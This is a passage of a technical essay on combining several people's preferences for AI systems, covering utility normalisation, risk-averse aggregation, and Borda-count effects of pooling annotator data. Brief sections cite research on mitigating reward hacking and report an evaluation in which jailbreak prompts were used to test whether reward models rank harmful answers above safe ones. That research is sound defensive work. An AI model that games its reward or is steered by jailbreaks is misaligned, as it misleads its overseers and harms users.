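The opposite mistake is to treat Ada as a group of people with different preferences. An assistant that took the 60% and 40% as fixed shares of that group would have no reason to ask her anything. If it tried to be fair to both types by giving her quiet evenings on 60% of Fridays, it could expect 0.68 per evening. It could have learned what she wanted every week by asking her one question.

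Disagreement within a crowd can also look like unreliable data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a learning system that gives less weight to a reward when annotators rate it differently, or when the system's own value estimates disagree. In tests with three simulated annotators, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The method makes sense when annotators give noisy reports of the same thing. In the library, however, sixty members value the concert at 0 and forty value it at 2. The standard deviation is 0.98, compared with 0.49 for the quiet evening. A simple version of the method might subtract half the standard deviation from each average. The concert would then score 0.31 and the quiet evening 0.36, so the assistant would cancel the concert because opinions about it vary, even though the assistant knows every member's opinion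 exactly.

Anonymous forced choices cannot show which situation the assistant is in. Suppose it has a hundred forms, sixty for the quiet evening and forty for the concert. These could come from a group in which every member leans slightly towards quiet evenings and would choose one 60% of the time, from one in which sixty members always want quiet and forty always want music, or from one in which only twenty members have any preference, for quiet, and the other eighty ticked a box at random because the form required an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of such choices can distinguish cases like these.

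Asking the same person twice can distinguish the first two cases. In both, two different members disagree 48% of the time. If everyone only leans towards quiet, one member asked twice will also give different answers 48% of the time, but if tastes are fixed she never will. A "no preference" box would reveal the third case. Depending on the case, the right response is to average out the noise, serve people separately, or ask more questions. In simulations built to match the theory, a rule that used only anonymous answers was little better than guessing at picking the right response. The method of asking twice assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on her first. A member who remembers her first answer and repeats it could make a passing whim look like a lasting taste.

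### Rules other than the average

If the library holds an event every Friday and maximises the average, it will choose the concert every week, and sixty of the hundred members will never get the evening they want. If the concert were worth 1 to type C members instead of 2, the library would choose the quiet evening every week and the forty Cs would get nothing. Alternating between the two events never gives a higher weighted sum than holding the better one every week.

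Other rules do favour a mixture. If *q* is the share of Fridays with a quiet evening, a Q gets *q* on average and a C gets 2(1 − *q*).

The best-known alternative is to maximise the utility of the worst-off type. On a single Friday, the two evenings tie under this rule because each leaves one type with 0. Over many Fridays, the assistant should hold a quiet evening two-thirds of the time, which gives both types 0.67.

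Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a less extreme rule called conditional value at risk, which averages only over the worst cases. In the library, the assistant might average over the worst-served half of the members. With a quiet evening, that half is forty Cs with 0 and ten Qs with 1, which averages 0.2. With a concert, it is fifty Qs with 0, which averages 0, so the quiet evening wins. The quiet evening wins whenever the assistant averages over more than 40% and less than 80% of the members. Above 80%, the result is close enough to the plain average that the concert wins again.

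Another risk-averse rule, the entropic risk measure, gives each type an extra penalty when it does badly. It scores an option as

−(1/*k*) · log E[exp(−*k* · utility)],

where a higher *k* means more caution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) shows how this changes the weights during learning, by multiplying each reward function's probability by exp(−*k* · its expected return under the current policy) and rescaling. If the assistant currently plans a concert and *k* is 1, type Q's weight rises from 0.60 to 0.92, which pushes the next revision of the plan towards quiet evenings.

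The Nash product multiplies everyone's utilities instead of adding them. With sixty Qs and forty Cs, the assistant maximises *q*⁰·⁶ × (2(1 − *q*))⁰·⁴, which gives *q* = 0.6. Each type gets its preferred evening in proportion to its share of the membership. Doubling one type's utilities multiplies the product by a constant, so the answer does not depend on the units, though it does depend on where each person's utility scale has its zero.

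| Rule | Choice for one Friday | Quiet evenings over many Fridays | Average for a Q | Average for a C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Concert (0.8 against 0.6) | None | 0 | 2 |
| Worst-off type | Tie at 0 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average of the worst-served half | Quiet (0.2 against 0) | 67% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entropic, *k* = 1 | Quiet (0.48 against 0.42) | 57% | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Nash product | Tie at 0 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.80 |

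These rules have different effects when applied to one person and to a crowd. Brown and colleagues designed theirs for uncertainty about a single demonstrator's reward function. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object should assume that hitting it might be disastrous, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner can be wrong about a new carpet pattern without doing much harm. But too much caution is also harmful, since a car that plans only for the worst case may never merge onto a busy motorway. Brown and colleagues therefore let the user set a balance between the average and the worst cases. When the same formula covers a crowd, that setting controls how much extra weight the machine gives to the people it serves worst, rather than how cautious it is about being mistaken.

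Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's theorem links these two attitudes. A person whose utility is the square root of their well-being would rather have 5 units of well-being for certain than an even chance of 10 or nothing. The sum of two such people's utilities is likewise higher when each has 5 units (4.5) than when one has 10 and the other has none (3.2). A weighted sum can therefore give some priority to people who are badly off, provided the utilities already reflect that priority.

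The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a machine which maximises expected utility, but not a weighted sum of people's utilities, risks choosing something that everyone thinks is worse. A rule that adds further concern for equality carries this risk. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

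In the library example, suppose there is also a talk that both types value at 0.3, and that the assistant maximises the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. Tossing a coin between the quiet evening and the concert always leaves somebody with 0, so the assistant prefers the talk. But the coin toss gives a Q an expected utility of 0.5 and a C an expected utility of 1, so every member would prefer the coin toss.

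The assistant can avoid this by comparing what each person can expect before the coin lands, as the rules in the table do for many Fridays. It then respects unanimity but no longer maximises expected utility, because it may prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. One commenter on the post thought this could be reasonable. For example, suppose one agent wants the universe full of paperclips, another wants it full of staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning a fight for control. Guaranteeing either outcome leaves one agent worse off than fighting, while a coin toss gives each a 50% chance. If fairness or bargaining matters in this way, the premise to question is that the machine must maximise expected utility.

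### Are preferences the right thing to add up?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that satisfying people's combined preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system, and some of their reasons would apply even if a machine knew those preferences perfectly. One is that the preferences people report may not be the ones that matter. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but that is poor evidence that the chatbot should write them. And if most annotators fail to notice some kind of discrimination, they will outvote the people it harms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, or that the people most at risk should have more say about what counts as harmful.

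They argue that a person cannot always rank her own options. If so, comparing her gains with someone else's is harder still, and it requires a moral argument that utility theory does not supply. They add that a single system could not feasibly compute the best outcome for humanity, that no developer has an incentive to build an impartial one, and that building it would concentrate enormous power. They would have the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, as societies do with the rules of the road. The library's members, for example, might agree to alternate between the two evenings, and the assistant would follow their agreement. Preferences would still be useful as evidence about people's values.

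The best reply starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that any machine that maximises expected utility and respects unanimity acts as though it had assigned weights to people, whether or not anyone calculated them. Negotiated standards also favour some people over others, and writing down the weights makes this easier to see and dispute. Harsanyi compared assigning these weights to making decisions with little evidence. A rational person has to act as if she had assigned probabilities, even if the facts do not determine them, and a rational and impartial person likewise has to act as if she had compared people's gains.

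Danan and colleagues address the worry about options that people cannot rank by extending the theorem to people with incomplete preferences. They describe each person with a set of utility functions instead of one. The group's preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums, and one option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every sum in the set. Suppose type C's value for the concert could be anything from 1 to 2. The concert's score then ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 while the quiet evening scores 0.6, so neither is better overall. The same method can represent definite preferences that the machine has only partly learned.

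These replies are convincing for decisions like the library's, where one choice affects everyone and any choice involves a trade-off. They do less to answer the objection about which preferences to add, since a theorem about combining utilities cannot establish whether those utilities should describe enjoyment, welfare or considered moral judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, and the theorem does not apply without that premise. Even its defenders need a separate way to choose the weights. When readers of the post on CEV worried about a "utility monster", someone who gains far more from resources than anyone else, its author suggested multiplying that person's utility function by a small number, but the theorem would equally permit a large one.

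### How current language models handle conflicting users

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 language models in simulated workplaces where several people give one assistant instructions. They describe the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and confidentiality. The researchers fixed the weights, so the tests measure how well a model follows given priorities, and none of the models had to learn how much each person should count.

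The models' chat formats provided only one role for end users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into that role and label each with a name.

In one task, instructions from people with more authority override conflicting instructions from people with less. Gemini 3 Pro was best at identifying which requests to follow, scoring 97.3 out of 100, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, the model with the best overall results.

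Conflict may not explain all of this drop. In a follow-up with four older models, the researchers removed the other users and left a single request from someone with top authority. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Qwen3-30B and 6 for GPT-4o-mini, but it hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the two stronger models, the requests in the conflict cases may have been harder.

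There is better evidence that models struggle to keep track of separate people. In another task, the assistant had to schedule a meeting by finding out when each participant was free, with everyone's needs counting equally. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding 80.1% of the time. When one organiser answered for everybody, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models in the follow-up. The absolute success rates depend on the language model that plays the users, and using a weaker one lowered them by 3 to 28 points. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

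The researchers also tested whether models had built-in biases about who should count most. They gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models that authority depended on responsibility for the task, not job title. Three of the four models followed instructions about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to seniority despite the instructions.

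## How can different people's inferred utilities be put on one scale?

In a weighted sum, a type's influence on the choice between two evenings is its probability multiplied by the gap between its two utilities. With 60% on type Q and 40% on type C, that comes to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Q and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for C, so the library holds the concert. This happens only because type C's utilities run from 0 to 2. The assistant gets the 40% from Bayes' rule, but somebody has to choose the 2, because Harsanyi's theorem does not determine it.

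Suppose a programmer rewrites type C's utilities as 0 and 20. Nobody's preferences change, but type C now has ten times the influence, and the assistant holds the concert whenever the probability of C is above 5%, instead of 33%. If the programmer writes both types' utilities as 0 and 1, the quiet evening wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The assistant therefore needs a normalisation rule to fix the unit of each utility function before adding them together.

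### Choosing a unit

The simplest rule divides each utility function by its range, so that everyone's best and worst options are one unit apart. Other rules divide by the standard deviation, which gives every function the same variance, or by the distance from the average option to the best one. For a utility function *u* over *n* options with average *m*, the divisors are:

- range: max *u* − min *u*
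- standard deviation: √(Σ(*u* − *m*)² / *n*)
- best minus average: max *u* − *m*.

The zero point needs no rule, because adding a constant to a utility function raises every option's score equally.

With only two options, all three rules lead to the same choice, because after rescaling, types differ only in which option they prefer. With a longer programme, the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the library adds a film and a talk. A Q still values only the quiet evening, at 1, while a C values everything except the quiet evening at 2. In a second example, the programme instead has ten events: five interchangeable quiet evenings, which a Q values at 1 each, one concert, which a C values at 2, and four events that nobody wants. In both cases, all other utilities are 0. The table gives the quiet evening's score, then the concert's.

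| Rule | Two events | Four events | Ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | Concert (0.6 against 0.8) | Concert (0.6 against 0.8) | Concert (0.6 against 0.8) |
| Range | Quiet (0.6 against 0.4) | Quiet (0.6 against 0.4) | Quiet (0.6 against 0.4) |
| Variance | Quiet (1.2 against 0.8) | Quiet (1.39 against 0.92) | Concert (1.2 against 1.33) |
| Best minus average | Quiet (1.2 against 0.8) | Concert (0.8 against 1.6) | Quiet (1.2 against 0.44) |

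The four-event programme shows a fault in the last rule. Type C is easy to please, so its average event is close to its best, and dividing by that small distance inflates all of type C's utilities. Yet type C's preferences are type Q's turned upside down. The philosophers MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* because it treats such mirror images differently.

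### Armstrong's axioms

One way to choose among these rules is to list the properties a good rule should have. Stuart Armstrong did this for a single agent that is unsure of its own utility function, with no bargaining or threats. The agent rescales each candidate function independently of the others, then adds them up, weighted by probability. Small changes in the probabilities should not make the result jump, and relabelling the options should not matter. Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* then tests the rules against four further axioms.

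*Utility reflection* requires that a function and its opposite get units of the same size. *Cloning indifference* requires that adding a copy of an option, with the same value as the original under every candidate function, changes nothing. The two *irrelevance* axioms concern events, such as a coin toss, that make no difference to utility under any candidate function. An agent that sees the coin before acting has more strategies to choose from, such as "quiet if heads, concert if tails", but they offer it nothing new. The weak axiom requires that ruling out one side of the coin make no difference. The strong axiom extends this to cases where the agent might also observe something else at that point.

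Range normalisation satisfies all four. Best minus average fails reflection and cloning. Variance normalisation satisfies reflection and weak irrelevance but fails the other two.

The ten-event programme shows how variance normalisation fails when options are cloned. With one quiet evening, one concert and one unwanted event, the method picks the quiet evening. Copying the quiet evening and the unwanted event until there are ten events switches the choice to the concert. Armstrong thinks cloning matters less if the agent has a measure of how much each option counts. The five quiet evenings could then share the weight of one, but somebody would have to decide which events are copies of each other.

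Best minus average can naturally be interpreted as the value of information. It equals the utility that an agent with no idea of its own utility function would gain on average by learning it, if the agent would otherwise pick an option at random. The value of this information is a strange basis for deciding how much a person should count.

### The case for variance

MacAskill and colleagues mainly discuss uncertainty between moral theories, though they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They want a rule that gives theories "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories have equal influence over decisions.

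They argue that range normalisation fails this test badly. Suppose Sophie gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Once both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad under the first as ten billion lives of agony are under the second. Sophie would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the ban were only one in a hundred million. Range normalisation uses only the extremes, so it favours a theory that sorts everything into two classes over one that places most options in between.

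The first of their two main arguments for variance is geometric. If we plot each utility function as a point, with one axis per option, the points where all options have the same utility form a diagonal line, which represents complete indifference. A function on that line has no influence, so a function's distance from the line measures its influence. Type Q is at (1, 0), which is 0.71 from the line, and type C is at (0, 2), which is 1.41 away. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalising it means equalising the variance. The argument depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. Other standard distance measures lead to equalising the range, or the average distance from the median, instead.

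The second argument is based on the idea of voting power. If one theory is given slightly more probability, without knowing which options or rival theories will be involved, the change matters only if it tips a close decision between two options. The chance of that is proportional to the gap between the values the theory assigns to them, and the benefit by the theory's own standard is that same gap. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Someone who cares only about the chance of tipping a decision should equalise the average gap across theories instead of the variance.

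The authors discuss the obvious objection that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory that implies more is at stake should perhaps have more influence. They disagree about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare. The objection weakens the case for applying the rule to Ada, because the assistant owes nothing to the hypothesis that she is a C and should simply try to serve her well. The case is stronger for a crowd of sixty Qs and forty Cs, because either group can reasonably complain if the other's votes count double.

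The rule's results also depend on which options are on the list. If the assistant normalises afresh for each decision, it treats every decision as equally important to everyone. A member who barely cares about the colour of the chairs then has as much say over it as one who cares a lot. MacAskill and colleagues show that this approach can also produce cyclic preferences. For example, if 40% of the probability is on a theory that ranks three options *C*, *B*, *A* from best to worst, 30% on one that ranks them *A*, *C*, *B*, and 30% on one that ranks them *B*, *A*, *C*, then an agent deciding between two at a time prefers *B* to *A*, *C* to *B*, and *A* to *C*.

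They would therefore normalise once, over all the decisions a person might ever face, weighted by how likely those decisions seemed before any evidence. They admit this is much harder in practice, because people often have little idea where an option falls in so wide a range. The narrow version is easier in applied work. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains software-engineering agents partly on comparisons between their own attempts at a task. The fitted scores have no common scale across tasks, so the method divides them by their standard deviation within each group of attempts that had the same outcome. A group whose attempts differ trivially therefore gets the same spread as one whose attempts differ greatly.

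In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) defends normalising without making any claim about people's true scales. If an outcome achieves 80% of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, no other outcome can give everyone more than 1.25 times the utility they get from this one, whatever units their real utilities come in. This guards against waste, but it does not help decide between a Q and a C when one has to lose.

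### Two systems that had to choose

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents that divide their credence between a version of utilitarianism that counts every harm and a version of deontology that counts only harms the agent causes. The agents face trolley problems in a small grid world, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The credences are fixed in advance, so the experiments test only how to combine the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that weighting each theory's rewards by its credence would favour a theory whose rewards were measured in "micro-utils", because the numbers would be larger.

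They first tried a voting scheme in which each theory has a learner with a fixed budget of votes. Both learners spent everything on their favourite action, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. With a third action available as a compromise, the agents almost never took it. The other scheme, variance voting, takes the action with the highest value of

Σ credence × (value of the action − average value of all actions) / *σ*,

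where *σ*² is the theory's variance across actions, averaged over the situations the agent meets. Because of that averaging, a dilemma with more lives at risk still counts for more. Variance voting also chose the compromise when the two credences were close.

It was less reliable when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory would ever choose this action, but adding it switched many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, because it raised utilitarianism's variance far more than deontology's. In a single dilemma with five people on the main track, the agent normally diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%, but adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to 89%. The agent's designers could delete the doomsday action, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to handle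 subtler cases. Similarly, a library could reduce the Cs' influence by listing an event that only they would dread.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines reward functions learned from different experts' demonstrations. The system trains a policy to imitate each expert, then divides that expert's reward function by the size of the total reward the policy earns. A judge compares pairs of the agent's behaviours, and the system uses these comparisons to update a posterior over the weights on the reward functions. The agent trains on the sum of the reward functions, weighted by the posterior's mean. This posterior is over the weights themselves, whereas the library assistant's is over preference types.

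Peschl and colleagues normalise reward functions mainly to keep learning stable. If one reward function had very large values, a single answer from the judge could rule out most of the possible weights. Remaining differences in scale should matter less, because the judge's answers also determine the weights. In one test, an agent had to balance staying at a fire extinguisher against escorting six lost people to safety. After ten answers from a simulated judge, it consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it closely matched the judge's priorities.

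The divisor depends on where each reward function has its zero. If we add 10 to both of type Q's utilities, they become 11 and 10, and dividing by 11 shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.09. A more basic limitation is that the judge, not the experts, compares different people's utilities. That may be reasonable if the judge is someone with a legitimate claim to decide, such as an elected library board, but the experts' demonstrations do not justify the resulting weights.

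### The comparison hidden in the choice model

So far the utility functions have come with units that somebody could change. A machine that learns utilities from choices gets its units from the choice model. In the Boltzmann model, if someone picks their favourite of two options with probability *p*, the inferred gap between them is

gap = (1/*β*) · log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose the designers set *β* to 1 for everyone. Ada picks the quiet evening 73% of the time, so her inferred gap is 1. Ben picks the concert 88% of the time, so his is 2. These are the utilities of type Q and type C. Ben may care twice as much as Ada, or he may read the programme carefully while she fills in the form distracted. The library's concert may therefore have won only because the Cs choose more consistently.

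In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise in someone's choices lowers the share they get right from 90% to 75%. A machine with a fixed *β* would infer that the person now cared half as much.

Some economists would defend treating consistency as a measure of intensity. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth proposed the just-noticeable difference as a unit for comparing people's utilities. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) build on this idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, where a person prefers one option to another only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold *δ*. They assume that when a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person does, and treats it as immaterial if that person cannot notice it. It follows that society must add up people's utilities, weighting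 each person's by 1/*δ*, so that one noticeable difference counts equally for everyone.

Psychologists usually define a noticeable difference as one that people detect 75% of the time. In the Boltzmann model, this corresponds to a utility gap of 1.1/*β*. Designers who give everyone the same *β* therefore give everyone the same threshold, which adopts Edgeworth's proposal even if they didn't intend to.

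The proposal fits some moral intuitions well. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled person notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space, while a healthy person may not, and that $100 makes fewer noticeable differences to a rich person than to a poor one. They accept that the proposal looks wrong in other cases. It seems most doubtful when the noise comes from distraction, tiredness or a confusing form, since none of these makes an outcome matter less to the person choosing.

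Shrinkage towards the prior also affects how much weight each person's preferences get. Suppose the assistant starts with a bell-curve prior for each member's gap, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and keeps *β* at 1. The most probable gap is 0.40 for a member who picks the concert once, 1.06 for one who picks it seven times out of eight, and 1.83 for one who picks it 88 times out of 100. All three may want the concert equally, but it would take five members who had each picked it once to outweigh one who had picked the alternative 88 times out of 100.

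This caution is sensible for Ada alone, but when many people's estimates are combined, it gives more influence to those who have left more records. It works better to normalise the types first and then average over them than to stretch everyone's estimate to the same range afterwards, which would make a newcomer's single click count as a firm preference. With both types on a scale from 0 to 1, one quiet choice gives a 73% probability of Q and an expected gap of 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. As evidence accumulates, everyone's gap approaches 1. More consistent people get there sooner but end up with no more influence than anyone else. This works because the designers have decided that each type should have the same range.

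Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with a probability of being preferred, which reduces the effect of consistency but doesn't remove it. Ada's gap becomes 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 and Ben's becomes 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Nobody's gap can exceed 1, but Ben still has about 1.65 times Ada's influence.

### Does a separate *β* for each person solve the problem?

If people differ in how consistently they choose, the machine could try to estimate a *β* for each of them. It can't do this from choices alone, because they depend only on *β* multiplied by the gap. Ben's 88% fits a *β* of 1 with a gap of 2 and a *β* of 2 with a gap of 1 equally well. If the second pair is right for all forty Cs, the library should hold the quiet evening.

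Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, make this argument against a line of research on travel and consumer choice. In several studies, researchers had let both consistency and tastes vary randomly between people, and concluded from the better fit that they had separated the two. Hess and Rose show that the fit improved because the models allowed a more flexible distribution for the product of consistency and tastes. Observing more kinds of choice doesn't solve the problem either. With enough of them, the machine can learn that Ben's preference for a concert over a talk is three times as strong as his preference for a talk over a quiet evening. But if every one of his gaps looks twice as large as Ada's, it can't determine whether he cares more or chooses more consistently. With a prior on *β*, the machine will produce an answer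 determined by the prior.

Attention can also vary from one question to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where the options are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden". In hidden cases the options differ a lot, but the difference is hard to spot, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. Both kinds can produce choices that split almost evenly. Xing proves that if attention can vary and people may also have default habits, such as picking the first answer, then any set of utilities can explain the observed choices. Neither more data of the same kind nor a Bayesian prior can by itself recover the right set.

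A separate *β* for each person does work when people are judging the same thing. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) give each teacher a separate *β*, but they assume that it is known in advance and that all the teachers share one reward function. They find that a less reliable teacher is often more informative, because occasional mistakes show that the gap between two options is small, while a perfectly consistent teacher reveals only which option is better. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) fits a separate slope and offset for each expert who rates answers to questions about mental healthcare, because some experts are stricter than others. The experts' ratings can be put on one scale because the model assumes that each answer has a single underlying quality. Ada and Ben share no such standard, because they want different evenings.

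Other evidence, such as response times, can help. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times can often reveal what someone prefers without any assumption about how the noise in their choices is distributed. But using them to compare how strongly two people feel assumes that a second's hesitation means the same for everyone, and some people are slower in general. Boutilier suggested money as a common unit, but it has a similar problem. A rich C might pay more for a concert than a poor Q could pay for a quiet evening, even if the evening matters more to the Q than the concert does to the C.

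## What happens when many people's answers are pooled without names?

Comparing Ada's utilities with Ben's is hard even when the assistant knows who made which choices. Developers of language models often pool the comparisons from all their annotators and fit a single Bradley-Terry utility function to them, as if one person had made every choice. When annotators disagree, the fitted function still favours some of them over others, although nobody decided whom it should favour.

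In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a momentary slip, and which of two sets of instructions the annotator was following. They imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on the pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

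### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

An option's *Borda count* is its average share of wins against the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry function fitted to pooled answers ranks the options by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate adjustable score for each option.

Let *p*(*a*, *c*) be the share of comparisons between *a* and *c* that *a* wins, and let *û*(*a*) be the fitted score of *a*. The model predicts that *a* beats *c* with probability *σ*(*û*(*a*) − *û*(*c*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. At that point no small change to any one score can help, which means that for every option *a*

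Σ *σ*(*û*(*a*) − *û*(*c*)) = Σ *p*(*a*, *c*).

Both sums run over all options *c*, and comparing an option with itself counts as half a win. Each option's predicted wins therefore equal its recorded wins. The left side is the same increasing function of *û*(*a*) for every option, so an option with more recorded wins must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper by mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Zermelo assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model generated the results. The proof does not need that assumption, so the theorem holds even when the people being pooled agree on nothing.

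With two options, the Borda count is the share of votes. If sixty Qs and forty Cs never err, the quiet evening gets 60% of the votes on the library's forms, and the fitted function scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. But the concert has the higher average utility, 0.8 against 0.6. The forms would be the same even if the Cs valued the concert at 200, because a person who never errs gives the same answer however much she cares.

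Mistakes add some information. With *β* = 1, the quiet evening's share is

0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.486,

so the pooled forms now favour the concert. The Cs have more at stake and slip less often than the Qs, and this shows up in the total. The effect is fragile, however. Once *β* rises above about 1.3, slips become too rare to outweigh the Qs' majority and the quiet evening wins again.

Noise in people's choices also cannot show how strong a very strong preference is, since nobody can choose an option more than 100% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with *β* = 1 in which 70% of people prefer an option by 1 and the other 30% oppose it by a larger amount *M*. If *M* is 3 or more, the option lowers average utility, but the pooled fit still favours it however large *M* is.

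Pooling also normalises people's utilities in a way that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, when people don't err, an option's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each person's ranking. The fit therefore replaces utilities with ranks, and ranks depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the library adds a second concert, which everyone likes slightly less than the first. The quiet evening wins 60% of its comparisons with either concert. The first concert wins 40% against the quiet evening and 100% against the second concert, an average of 70%, so it now ranks first even though nobody has changed her mind about the two original events.

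This matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, though someone still has to define similarity.

The pooled ranking always matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The library example meets neither condition, because anyone who likes the concert dislikes the quiet evening, and vice versa, and opinions about the concert vary twice as much as opinions about the quiet evening.

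Some people may prefer a Borda count to an average. It favours options that most people find acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe this as compromise over narrow majorities, although critics think it rewards blandness. A Borda count also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. That hurts the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme people could be dangerous. Developers could reasonably choose this rule, but they should do so knowingly.

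Many projects also depart from it unintentionally. Some reduce each set of answers to a majority vote before fitting the model, which discards the size of each majority and ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Real reward models also have no separate score for each response, because they must score responses they have never seen. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

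### Learning a spread of utilities

*Distributional preference learning* replaces an option's single score with a probability distribution over the utilities that different people, or different objectives, might give it. Wherever hidden context matters, this distribution should stay wide even with unlimited data, unlike an ordinary posterior, which would narrow to a point.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried two versions. One learns a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *s* for each option, and predicts that *a* beats *b* with probability

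Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*_b) / √(*s*ₐ² + *s*_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. The other, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. Either version also yields a figure called *r*², the share of all variation in utility that the options themselves account for. A low *r*² is a sign that something outside the data is affecting the answers.

They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models did not mark which half each comparison came from. For the mean-and-variance version, *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. For the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower *r*² on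 the combined data showed that it mixed two objectives.

The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious variants judge a response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
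|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model until the researchers added caution. Caution worked because a harmful but helpful answer scores well on one objective and badly on the other, so its scores are spread widely. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train chatbots with them.

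The same caution is harder to defend when the spread comes from differences in taste. Like discounting rewards on which annotators disagree, it would penalise the concert for dividing the members. The method also treats the utilities of two options as independent draws, which ignores how each member's utilities are related. In the library, the quiet evening is worth 1 to 60% of members and the concert is worth 2 to 40%. If we draw the two utilities independently from these correct distributions and split ties evenly, the quiet evening wins 48% of the time. The real figure is 60%, because the members who value the quiet evening are exactly those who don't value the concert. The method would therefore choose wrong distributions that fit the forms better than the true ones.

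### How much average utility can pooling lose?

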